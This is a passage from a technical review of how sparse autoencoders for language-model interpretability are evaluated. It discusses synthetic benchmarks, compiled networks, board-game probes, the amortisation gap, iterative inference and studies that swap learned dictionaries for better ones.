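*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) explains why we should expect such reversals. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK makes features compete, which lets it separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input and so handles a mixture of simple and complex concepts badly. Whoever designs a generator decides which of these conditions hold, and so has some influence over which SAE performs best.

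Smaller changes can matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking held when they changed the correlations, firing rates and tree depth. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more from sample to sample, plain SAEs with an L1 penalty (the λ‖h‖₁ term) had the best MCC, and they could not explain why. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs recover 99.9% of features, but only 43% when firing rates vary between features.

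Rankings can conflict even on data from the same generator. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a test on SynthSAEBench data, with different training settings and a metric that averages best matches without pairing features one to one. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest of four types, with 0.375 at 100 active features, and TopK SAEs scored highest, with 0.825. Because both the training settings and the metric changed, it's unclear which reversed the Matryoshka SAEs' position.

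Calibrating generators against real models would help, but nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of their generator's activations to a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, but acknowledge that they had no true values to copy for the number of features, correlations, hierarchy or superposition.

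The most serious limitation is that SynthSAEBench and most similar generators build every activation as a sparse sum of directions. An SAE's failure on such data is informative because the conditions are favourable. But no result on this data can show that real activations have a different form, because the generators produce only sparse sums.

Some generators relax the assumption by allowing features with several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds up points on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) also allows such features, and shows that an SAE can lower its loss slightly by covering a circle with many narrow features, which may leave fewer for rarer concepts. Both generators still assume a sum with few active parts.

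### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can also build a network whose computation they know, instead of generating activations directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The compiler translates each operation into an attention head or a block of neurons, arranges these in layers, and reserves separate, mutually perpendicular directions for each variable. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its compiled network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the inputs, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the running fraction.

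Tracr supplies correct versions of all four stages, including labels, because every variable has a name in the program. But the variables lie along perpendicular directions, which makes inference trivial because a simple projection reads each one exactly. These networks therefore can't be used to test what makes inference difficult in real models.

Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition by training a projection that compresses a compiled network into fewer dimensions. The "x" network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network used a separate direction for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a number along a single direction. The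 known program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train networks to follow a known algorithm instead of compiling them. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. During training, Gupta and colleagues run the program on one input but overwrite one of its variables with the value it takes on another input. They do the same to the part of the network assigned to that variable, and train the network until the two outputs agree. Unassigned parts could still affect the output, so they add a penalty whenever overwriting one of those parts changes it.

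The trained weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's weights do, since Tracr's are mostly zero. But the ground truth is slightly less certain, because setting unassigned parts to zero changed the output in some cases, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the networks may not entirely follow the intended algorithms.

Testing methods on networks whose algorithms are known can reveal differences that other tests miss. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, two methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a task, performed about equally in an earlier comparison based largely on circuits found by hand. On 16 InterpBench networks, which have known algorithms, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). InterpBench is less useful for testing SAEs because it identifies which head or block holds a variable, but not the direction inside it. Each network also performs only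 one task and has too few features to show superposition.

### Board games and hidden states

Even when a network learns its own representation of a game from game records, the rules determine the true state of the board at every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two networks trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. For chess, they defined 768 properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece, such as "there is a knight on f3", and added strategic properties such as pins. For Othello, they defined 128 properties.

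They scored SAEs in two ways. Coverage finds the single feature that best predicts each property and averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction selects features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, then uses them to rebuild the boards in another 1,000. The best scores for the board properties were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
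|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes recover nearly all of the board, which sets an upper bound for the SAEs. The SAEs collectively captured much of it, but few individual features matched a single property. The gap between the probes and the SAEs doesn't show which stage failed, because a probe replaces both the learned directions and the inference at once.

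The scores showed that SAEs with 8,192 features captured the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on standard measures, which don't use the board.

A statement about the board can be true without the network representing it. The SAE features tended to follow the player whose turn it was ("my king is pinned") rather than the colour of the pieces. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using only activations from just before White's move. Otherwise, a good feature for "my king" could have looked like a poor one for "the white king". They also chose the properties themselves, so a feature for a property they hadn't thought of gets no credit.

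Sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens, also provide a ground truth. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how these probabilities predict the geometry of a trained network's activations. For board games we know which properties hold, but here we also have a theoretical prediction of how the network should arrange them.

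In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) validated an SAE-based search for these shapes on a network trained on such sequences, then applied the search to the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 promising groups of features. Levinson treats the result as preliminary because a group of features can form the right shape even if a position within the shape predicts nothing.

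Prompts can also bring known states into an ordinary language model. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), linear probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities from Qwen3.5-9B when the prompt consisted only of tokens from a hidden Markov model. For all but one type of process, the activations revealed more about those probabilities than the correct next-token predictions could. The ideal observer's probabilities are exact, but they are available only for artificial text.

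### Labelled text and images

With natural data, people have to supply the ground truth. A dataset might record the language of a text, the profession of the person it describes, or the number of stars in a review. One benchmark in the SAEBench suite uses 113 such datasets to test whether a few SAE features are enough to predict a label. Researchers can also compute a direction for each label and use these directions as a supervised dictionary.

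Labels provide much less information than a true code does. A restaurant review with a four-star label also has unlabelled content, such as food, prices, grammar and tone. If an SAE marks 80 features as active on that review, the label can help to check the few that concern the rating, but it can't show whether the others should be active or how strong any feature should be.

A label may not correspond to a single feature either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might store as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. An SAE that recovered both perfectly would have no single feature for the label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which uses image classes and Yelp star ratings as concepts, points out that an SAE may contain information about a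 class even if no feature is active on every example of it.

### The model's own activations

For one purpose, a language model supplies its own correct part. A researcher can replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The original activation is by definition a perfect reconstruction, so it sets the ceiling. Karvonen and colleagues use a common version of this score, called loss recovered:

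(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

Each H is the model's prediction loss when the activation is replaced by its reconstruction, replaced by zeros, or left unchanged. If these losses are 3.5, 8 and 3, the score is 0.9. The score also depends on the baseline. If zeroing the activation had raised the loss to 13, the same reconstruction would score 0.95.

This test needs no labels and works on any model whose activations we can read. But the original activation doesn't come with a list of the features in it, so the activation can replace only the combined output of the dictionary and inference. If the score is low, the reconstruction has lost something the model uses, but we can't tell whether the dictionary or inference is responsible.

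### Approximate oracles

When no correct part exists, a better one may still be useful. A per-sample solver such as FISTA can estimate the amortisation gap for a given dictionary. This works on real models because it doesn't require knowing the true features, but it assumes that the solver's objective, usually a balance of sparsity and reconstruction error, favours the right code.

People can stand in for the labelling stage by writing descriptions or checking them against examples, and they can correct intermediate outputs, as the crowdworkers did for the captioning system. Their judgement is expensive, and Karvonen and colleagues note that manual ratings of features depend on the rater's knowledge and tend to be inconsistent. Careful expert analysis can also be wrong. Lindner and colleagues cite "induction heads", attention heads that researchers had proposed as an explanation for how models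 learn from examples in a prompt. Later tests showed that the explanation needed changes even for small networks.

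## Does the encoder fail even when the dictionary is correct?

Comparing learned directions with true ones can't reveal a faulty encoder. In one toy network, a deliberately weak SAE learned a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to a true feature, but the encoder unit for that direction never fired when the feature appeared on its own.

### An example with four directions

Suppose a model stores four features in three dimensions:

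- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)
- d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

All four directions have length one, apart from rounding in d₃. An input contains d₁ and d₂, each at strength 1, so its activation is (1, 1, 0). The simplest encoder reuses the dictionary as its weights and projects the activation onto each direction.

| Direction | True strength | Projection | L1 minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
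| d₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₃ | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| d₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absent feature d₃ scores highest because it overlaps with both features that are present. An encoder that keeps the two highest scores will include d₃ and drop either d₁ or d₂. A threshold doesn't fix this, because any threshold that lets d₁ and d₂ through also lets d₃ through.

L1 minimisation finds the code whose strengths have the smallest total size among those that rebuild the activation exactly. If d₃ had a strength of t, rebuilding (1, 1, 0) would require a strength of 1 − 0.6t for both d₁ and d₂, and −0.53t for d₄ to cancel the third coordinate of d₃. For small positive t, the sizes add up to 2 − 1.2t + t + 0.53t = 2 + 0.33t, and all other nonzero values of t also give totals above 2. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, which is the true code.

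This holds beyond the example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With a suitable dictionary of m directions, L1 minimisation recovers every code with up to k active features from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions.

Practical solvers can do worse. FISTA's penalty makes its optimal code for this input at λ = 0.1 include d₃ at 0.07, alongside d₁ and d₂ at 0.86 each. The d₃ coefficient vanishes only as λ approaches zero. Basic matching pursuit is further off, because it picks d₃ first, at strength 1.2, and keeps it.

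### The interference formula

The example follows from a general formula. Let wⱼ be the direction of feature j, zⱼ its true strength, and eᵢ the encoder's weights for feature i. Before any threshold, the encoder's score for feature i is

eᵢ·y = (eᵢ·wᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ·wⱼ)zⱼ

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. If the encoder reuses the dictionary, eᵢ = wᵢ, and the score is feature i's true strength plus the sum of every other feature's strength times its overlap with feature i. For d₃, the score is 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

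A trained SAE's encoder weights can differ from its dictionary directions without either being wrong. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping directions, "cat" and "happy". If the encoder's weights for "cat" are perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and its weights for "happy" are perpendicular to the "cat" direction, it reads both features without interference.

With more features than dimensions, the encoder can't remove all interference this way, but it can still use regularities in the data. Suppose every input in the four-direction example contains exactly two features at strength 1. A unit that adds up the three coordinates and fires above 2 then detects d₃ perfectly, because pairs without d₃ add up to exactly 2 and pairs with it add up to 2.73. On more varied inputs, the unit misses d₃ when it occurs alone at strength 1, where the sum is 1.73, and fires wrongly when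 d₁ and d₂ both have strength 1.5, where the sum is 3.

### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Their theorem covers N features stored in M dimensions, with at most K active at once, where K is at least 2. M is smaller than N but large enough for compressed sensing to recover the codes. Under these conditions, an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU has a non-zero amortisation gap, however it is trained.

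The proof compares the encoder's scores for single features with its scores for pairs:

1. Give the encoder each feature on its own, and write its scores before the ReLU as the rows of an N × N table. The scores all come from activations with M dimensions through a linear map, so at most M rows can be linearly independent.
2. For the ReLU to return the right codes, each diagonal entry must equal the strength of the feature that is present. Every other entry must be zero or negative.
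3. Now give the encoder features 1 and 2 together. By linearity, the new scores are the sum of rows 1 and 2. The score for feature 1 must still equal its strength, so the contribution from row 2 has to be exactly zero. A negative entry was harmless when feature 2 was alone, because the ReLU removed it, but here it would lower the strength of feature 1.
4. The same holds for every pair, so all entries off the diagonal are zero. That makes all N rows independent, which contradicts step 1.

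The theorem requires the encoder to return the exact strengths for every allowed code. It shows that the encoder makes mistakes on some inputs, but not how many or how large. It therefore doesn't contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. Those proofs assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they allow approximate recovery or a small chance of failure. The theorem also doesn't rule out exact recovery by encoders with several layers or repeated passes, which can keep refining an estimate.

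### Worst cases and typical cases

How much the gap matters depends on how often features interfere badly. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear method needs roughly k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, to read every feature accurately on every input with k active features. Adding a bias and an activation function changes this requirement little. The requirement comes from inputs where all k features interfere in the same direction.

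On a typical input, much of the interference cancels. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that with random directions, roughly k log m dimensions are enough for a single projection to work with high probability. Random overlaps are about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. If k of them all add up, the interference is around k/√d, so keeping it below a fixed level requires d to grow with k². If their signs are random, the interference is only around √(k/d), and d only has to grow with k.

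Vompa's bound also makes it possible to put numbers on this. Without noise, a sufficient condition is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where ε is the largest error allowed in any strength and δ is the chance of failure. Take a million features, an error below 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%. An activation with 4,096 dimensions is then enough for about 26 active features at strength 1, whereas 100 active features would require about 15,300 dimensions. Since weaker features need a smaller ε, they would be lost sooner. The bound is somewhat conservative, but it suggests that one-pass inference could work well on very sparse activations and badly on denser ones.

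Random directions may not represent a language model's features well. Vompa notes that features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so their interference adds up instead of cancelling. This can help detect both features when they are present together, but it makes "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly.

### Three tests on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active in each sample. They compared an ordinary SAE with three other methods. One had the same decoder but used a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as its encoder, which adds at least one hidden layer. The other two were sparse coding and inference-time optimisation, which solves for the codes afresh on an existing dictionary. The table shows MCC over codes.

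| What the methods received | Methods compared | Result for the codes |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | SAE, MLP | Widest MLP about 0.1 above the SAE |
| True dictionary | SAE, MLP, inference-time optimisation | MLP nearly 10% above the SAE, inference-time optimisation highest |
| Neither | All four | Sparse coding over 10% above the rest, which were roughly equal |

The test with true codes gives the cleanest evidence against the encoder's design, because it involves no reconstruction objective that could explain the SAE's lower score. MLPs of every width overtook the SAE's final score after about the same amount of computation. But the MLPs' scores don't show the best an encoder could do, as even the best MLP reached an MCC of only about 0.6.

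When the methods received the true dictionary, the best score was about 0.75, but they didn't all have the same objective. O'Neill and colleagues trained the SAE and MLP encoders to minimise reconstruction error alone, while inference-time optimisation also had a penalty on total strength. Many codes can rebuild an activation perfectly, and only the penalty favours the sparse ones. Part of the gap between inference-time optimisation and the encoders could therefore come from the objective instead of from one-pass inference. The comparison between the SAE and the MLP doesn't have this problem, because both used the same objective.

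With neither part given, inference-time optimisation on the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as the SAE itself. On the true dictionary, it had been clearly better. This resembles the interaction in the invented two-by-two table. The dictionaries learned through MLPs and sparse coding also scored about 10% higher than the SAE's, which suggests that poor inference during training can harm the dictionary too. (Barin-Pacela and colleagues later tested solvers on frozen SAE dictionaries more directly.)

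### How far the results extend

Sixteen features is very few, so O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test with true codes using 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, with 500,000 samples. The gap between the SAE and the MLPs was slightly larger than before. They didn't report the other two tests at this scale.

They also varied the number of features, dimensions and active features in the small version with neither part given. Sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every setting, and by a wider margin where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. That fits the theorem, because a better encoder can help little where even an ideal solver can't recover the codes.

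Real features differ greatly in how often they fire. In another version of the data, a few features fired often and strongly while most fired rarely. The scores rose to about 0.8 with the true codes and 0.85 with the true dictionary. When neither was supplied, they fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank. So the uneven frequencies made inference easier but made the dictionary harder to learn, and a test that supplies the dictionary would not show the second effect.

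None of these versions includes correlated features or a varying number of active features. The paper also describes drawing feature strengths from a standard normal distribution, which would make about half of them negative. A ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers, so this would lower the scores of both the SAE and the MLP, but it might favour a solver that allows negative strengths.

O'Neill and colleagues also didn't test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, which have largely replaced the plain ReLU type. The sparse coding they compared with SAEs wasn't especially strong either. Least-angle regression, an established algorithm for the same problem, generally scored better than their implementation.

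### The result on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on GPT-2 small activations from 406 million tokens. Each learned a dictionary of 16,896 directions. The first used an ordinary SAE encoder, the second used an MLP encoder, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a per-sample method in which features suppress one another. LCA ran for 100 steps on each batch.

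Because the true features are unknown, they measured how well a language model could describe the learned ones. For each method, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 features, and a second copy used each description to predict which new examples would activate that feature. The MLP's features had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and LCA.

This counts against the worry that stronger encoders necessarily produce features people can't understand. It's much weaker evidence that the amortisation gap is what limits SAEs on real models. If it were, LCA should have improved too, since it doesn't use a fixed encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained LCA poorly, and they say the MLP's advantage still needs an explanation. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of inference. And a feature can be easy to describe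 even if the model doesn't use it. Other results on real models are mixed. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that relying less on a fixed encoder reduced several common faults, including features that never fire, while Vompa found that repeated refinement improved reconstruction for an image model but not for the language model Qwen3-4B.

Researchers also disagree about Bricken and colleagues' worry that a solver can be too strong. Garg and colleagues point out that a linearly accessible feature is available to the next layer in one step. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations come from many layers of computation, so restricting the encoder to a single layer is too strict. Vompa adds that transformers can in principle decode iteratively across their layers. It is unknown whether language models actually do this.

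### Explaining away

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extend the case against one-pass encoders to newer SAE types. Their theorem assumes that each feature is either on or off and that the activation includes random noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's but isn't parallel to it, any encoder that applies a fixed function to a single projection will, for some inputs, give the wrong probability that the feature is on. The theorem covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once their threshold is fixed, but not TopK SAEs, where a feature's output depends on all the other features' scores.

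The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues applies only when there are more features than dimensions, but this one applies even to two features in two dimensions. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with rain and a sprinkler. Both wet the lawn, but only rain wets the roof. If the lawn is wet, a wet roof makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, because rain already accounts for the wet lawn, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

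In their version, rain and the sprinkler each have a 10% chance of being on. The dictionary is known exactly: rain adds 2 to lawn wetness and 3 to roof wetness, and the sprinkler adds 2 to lawn wetness and nothing to roof wetness. The table gives the probability that the sprinkler is on when lawn wetness is 2.

| | Roof half wet (1.5) | Roof wet (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.292 | 0.033 |
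| Iterative inference | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best one-pass encoder found | 0.139 | 0.064 |

The one-pass encoder subtracts a fixed proportion of the roof's wetness from its evidence for the sprinkler, but the right amount to subtract depends on the rest of the input. So it underestimates the sprinkler's probability when the roof is half wet and overestimates it when the roof is fully wet. Iterative inference isn't exact either, because it treats the two features as independent given the evidence. Averaged over all inputs, its error was 0.0085 nats (a unit of information), compared with 0.0216 for the one-pass encoder.

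Vafaii and colleagues also prove that their iterative method beats every one-pass encoder of this kind on average, but only under a condition on the overlaps. For equally strong features in superposition, the condition is that each feature's strength is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. Above that, several explanations can each be locally optimal, and the guarantee no longer applies.

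### An SAE without an encoder

The method, called BeFOND, has no encoder. For each input, it starts with a prior probability for every feature and updates the probabilities over several rounds. In each round, evidence from the activation raises a feature's probability, overlapping features that are already likely lower it, and a further term pulls it back toward a reference value. The update is a natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the underlying parameters.

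BeFOND also learns its dictionary with natural gradients, which matters most for rare features. In ordinary training, a feature active on one input in a thousand contributes to only a thousandth of the updates, so its direction improves slowly. The natural gradient approximately corrects for this. So when BeFOND outperforms an SAE, the gain may come from better inference, better dictionary learning or both.

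On SynthSAEBench data, with 4,096 learned directions for 16,384 true features, BeFOND had an MCC over directions of about 0.80 in 384 dimensions, compared with 0.71 for JumpReLU and 0.62 for BatchTopK. To isolate the effect of inference, Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between features and kept the learning rate and other main settings the same. In 256 dimensions, where overlaps are largest, MCC was 0.281 without interactions and 0.686 when features could suppress one another. When they could only reinforce one another, nearly all of them switched on and MCC was 0.283. Each setting was trained only once, but the difference is large. These results show that inference during training can determine whether the dictionary is good. How well an encoder works with an already correct dictionary is a separate question.

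The comparison also complicates Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a more flexible encoding procedure produces worse dictionaries when overlaps are large. In 256 dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs had an MCC of 0.68, better than JumpReLU (0.56) and BatchTopK (0.49). Vafaii and colleagues used the same generator but didn't scale a child feature's strength by its parent's, and they trained the SAEs differently. Either change could explain the different result.

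They also trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 features, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, a test of whether changing a feature alters one attribute of the model's knowledge without disturbing others. BatchTopK scored 0.748 after the same 50 million tokens of training. BeFOND's accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same data. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK in the part of training they timed.

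Iterative inference alone doesn't seem to explain these gains. A baseline in the same experiment also inferred each code over repeated rounds, but learned its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It scored 0.685 on RAVEL and 0.751 on concept detection, below the one-pass SAEs on both.

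## Does better inference rescue a learned dictionary?

In practice, an SAE uses a dictionary it learned itself, and a stronger solver might make up for that dictionary's flaws. Barin-Pacela and colleagues published the fullest test of this idea in March 2026. They conclude that a better solver barely helps, because the learned directions are wrong. Their data support this for most of the SAEs they trained, but the results for one SAE type suggest the opposite, and the largest tests use too few samples to show much.

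### Combinations that never occur in training

An encoder can score well by learning which features usually appear together instead of learning to recognise each one. To expose this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues test on combinations of features absent from the training data. Each artificial input has k active features with strengths between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test data. Every feature occurs in training, so only the combinations are new. The main scores are MCC over codes and the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the codes to predict whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

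A version with three features in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain 1 and 3. Suppose the three directions are 120° apart, and feature 1's direction has length 2 while the others have length 1. Only one linear formula reads feature 1 correctly whenever it appears with feature 2. On inputs that contain feature 3, the same formula subtracts half of feature 3's strength:

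score = z₁ − ½z₃

This does no harm in training. Whenever feature 3 is present, feature 1 is absent, so the score is negative and the classifier correctly outputs no. In the test data, features 1 and 3 occur together at strength 0.8, which gives a score of 0.4, and the classifier misses feature 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy of such a classifier on the new combination. For these angles, the formula gives 75%, down from 100% in training, and every error is a miss.

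### The ceiling and DL-FISTA

FISTA with the true dictionary sets the performance ceiling. It learns nothing from the training data, so new combinations of features are no harder for it than familiar ones. With ten active features, its accuracy on new combinations stays at about 0.97 from 50 to 10,000 features. The study reports its MCC as at least 0.95 in one place and at least 0.83 in another.

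Reaching this ceiling requires enough dimensions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, FISTA's MCC rose sharply to nearly 1 at about 2k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. For 100 features with ten active, that is about 47 dimensions. SAEs also improved with more dimensions but levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5.

The study also uses DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary without an SAE encoder. DL-FISTA is classical dictionary learning that starts from random directions and uses FISTA as its solver. It works well up to 500 features. The classifier reached 0.92 accuracy on new combinations with DL-FISTA's codes, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

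However, a method can predict one label accurately and still represent the other features badly. At 10,000 features, the linear probe still had an AUC of about 0.93 on feature 1, meaning that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 93% of the time. Its MCC was 0.07, so it had failed on nearly all the other features. MCC is therefore the better score for comparing dictionaries.

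### The central swap

To test each trained SAE's dictionary separately from its encoder, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. They ran FISTA once starting from a code of zeros and once starting from the SAE's own code. The table also includes the other combinations of dictionary and inference.

| Dictionary | Inference | MCC over codes |
|---|---|---|
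| SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE | FISTA, started from zeros | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE | FISTA, started from the SAE's code | 0.15–0.4 |
| DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| True | FISTA | about 0.95 |
| True | SAE encoder | not tested |

The DL-FISTA range applies to the smaller problems, where DL-FISTA can learn a good dictionary. Replacing the encoder also did not consistently improve accuracy on new combinations.

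FISTA solves a convex problem, so its starting point makes no difference once it converges. After 100 rounds, it reaches the same code from either start, so the third row mainly confirms that FISTA had converged. When FISTA ran for only one to ten rounds, starting from a TopK SAE's code helped modestly, and starting from other SAEs' codes hardly helped.

The strongest evidence against the SAE's dictionary comes from comparing rows that use the same solver. With FISTA as the solver, replacing the SAE's dictionary with DL-FISTA's raises MCC from at most 0.4 to at least 0.75. This comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about the SAE encoder.

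### Correcting smaller parts

A dictionary column can be wrong in its length or its direction. The learned columns already had nearly the right lengths, and substituting the true lengths did not raise MCC, so the problem is in the directions. At 100 features, DL-FISTA's directions reached an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving sooner.

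Another swap keeps the SAE's support but recomputes the strengths by least squares, which finds the strengths that best reconstruct the activation. At 5,000 features, this made MCC worse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as confirmation that the support is wrong, which is consistent with their other measurements. The ReLU SAE marked about 120 features as active when only ten were, and its precision was 0.009, so about one of the 120 was right. Least squares can then give large strengths to more than a hundred wrong features, because it has no penalty to keep those strengths small.

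At 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35. According to the captions, the number of dimensions followed the compressed-sensing bound, which would give about 125 dimensions here. In 125 dimensions, pairing 5,000 random directions with the true ones would give a similarity of around 0.3. The matching between learned and true features is therefore nearly arbitrary, so the support figures don't show that the encoder chose badly from a usable dictionary.

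Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used SAE dictionaries as starting points for DL-FISTA. At 100 features, starting from a TopK SAE's dictionary gave an MCC of 0.87 immediately and 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU SAE dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds. SAE and random starts ended at the same MCC, so further training with a better solver could repair the flaws in the SAE dictionaries at this size. According to the study's text, the head start disappears at 5,000 features and above.

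### The TopK exception

At 100 features, the TopK SAE learned a good dictionary. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90% of them were close. The MCC of 0.87 above is DL-FISTA's score when it starts from this dictionary, before any update, so it appears to be the score of FISTA on the frozen TopK dictionary.

The TopK encoder did much worse with the same kind of dictionary. It marked the right number of features as active, but about half of them were the wrong ones (support precision was 0.49). In a separate experiment on sample size, also with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes levelled off at an MCC of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. Better inference therefore seems to about double the score, to 0.87. This isn't an exact swap, because the 0.87 was measured on new combinations and the lower scores on familiar ones. But new combinations should be harder,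 so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the gain.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat TopK as an exception because its dictionary is good. TopK is also their study's clearest case of an encoder failing even though the dictionary is nearly correct, as one would expect from the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues.

It's unclear whether TopK remains an exception at larger sizes, because the study's text and captions disagree. According to the text, TopK's advantage vanishes at 5,000 features, where its support precision falls to 0.03. But according to one caption, only TopK's support is useful at that size. The text also reports the head start for DL-FISTA at 100 features, while another caption reports it at 5,000.

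The text is probably right about the head start. DL-FISTA reached 0.94 from a random start in that experiment, and elsewhere in the study it failed to learn a dictionary of 5,000 features. The conflict over the support may only be one of wording. The TopK SAE's precision of 0.03 is several times higher than that of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but it still amounts to about one correct feature for every three inputs.

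### Penalties and dense codes

FISTA's results depend on the penalty λ. The main swap used λ = 0.1, but the SAEs had trained with a penalty of 0.0001. This mismatch could make a good dictionary look bad, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the swap with values of λ from 0.001 to 2. At 5,000 features, FISTA's best MCC was about 0.4 with the frozen SAE dictionary and about 0.95 with the true dictionary, compared with about 0.25 for the SAE encoder.

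Better inference closed about a fifth of the gap to the ceiling. This supports the conclusion that the dictionary is the stage that fails, but the effect is larger than one would expect from the near-identical ranges in the main swap. For someone who has to use a trained SAE as it is, going from 0.25 to 0.4 could be worth the extra computation.

The SAEs may have been poor examples of their type, especially the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs that switched on about 90% of their features. With 100 features and 47 dimensions, such an SAE has about 90 strengths to adjust and only 47 numbers to match. Almost any set of directions can then rebuild the activations, so training does little to favor the true ones. A stronger sparsity penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

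The sample-size experiment raises the same doubt. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training set grew. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that the extra training led the JumpReLU SAE to a poor local solution. They used the same optimiser settings for all SAE types, so better tuning might have prevented the drop. The ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly with up to 100,000 samples, which shows that a shortage of data wasn't limiting them at this size.

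### Opposite verdicts from the same study

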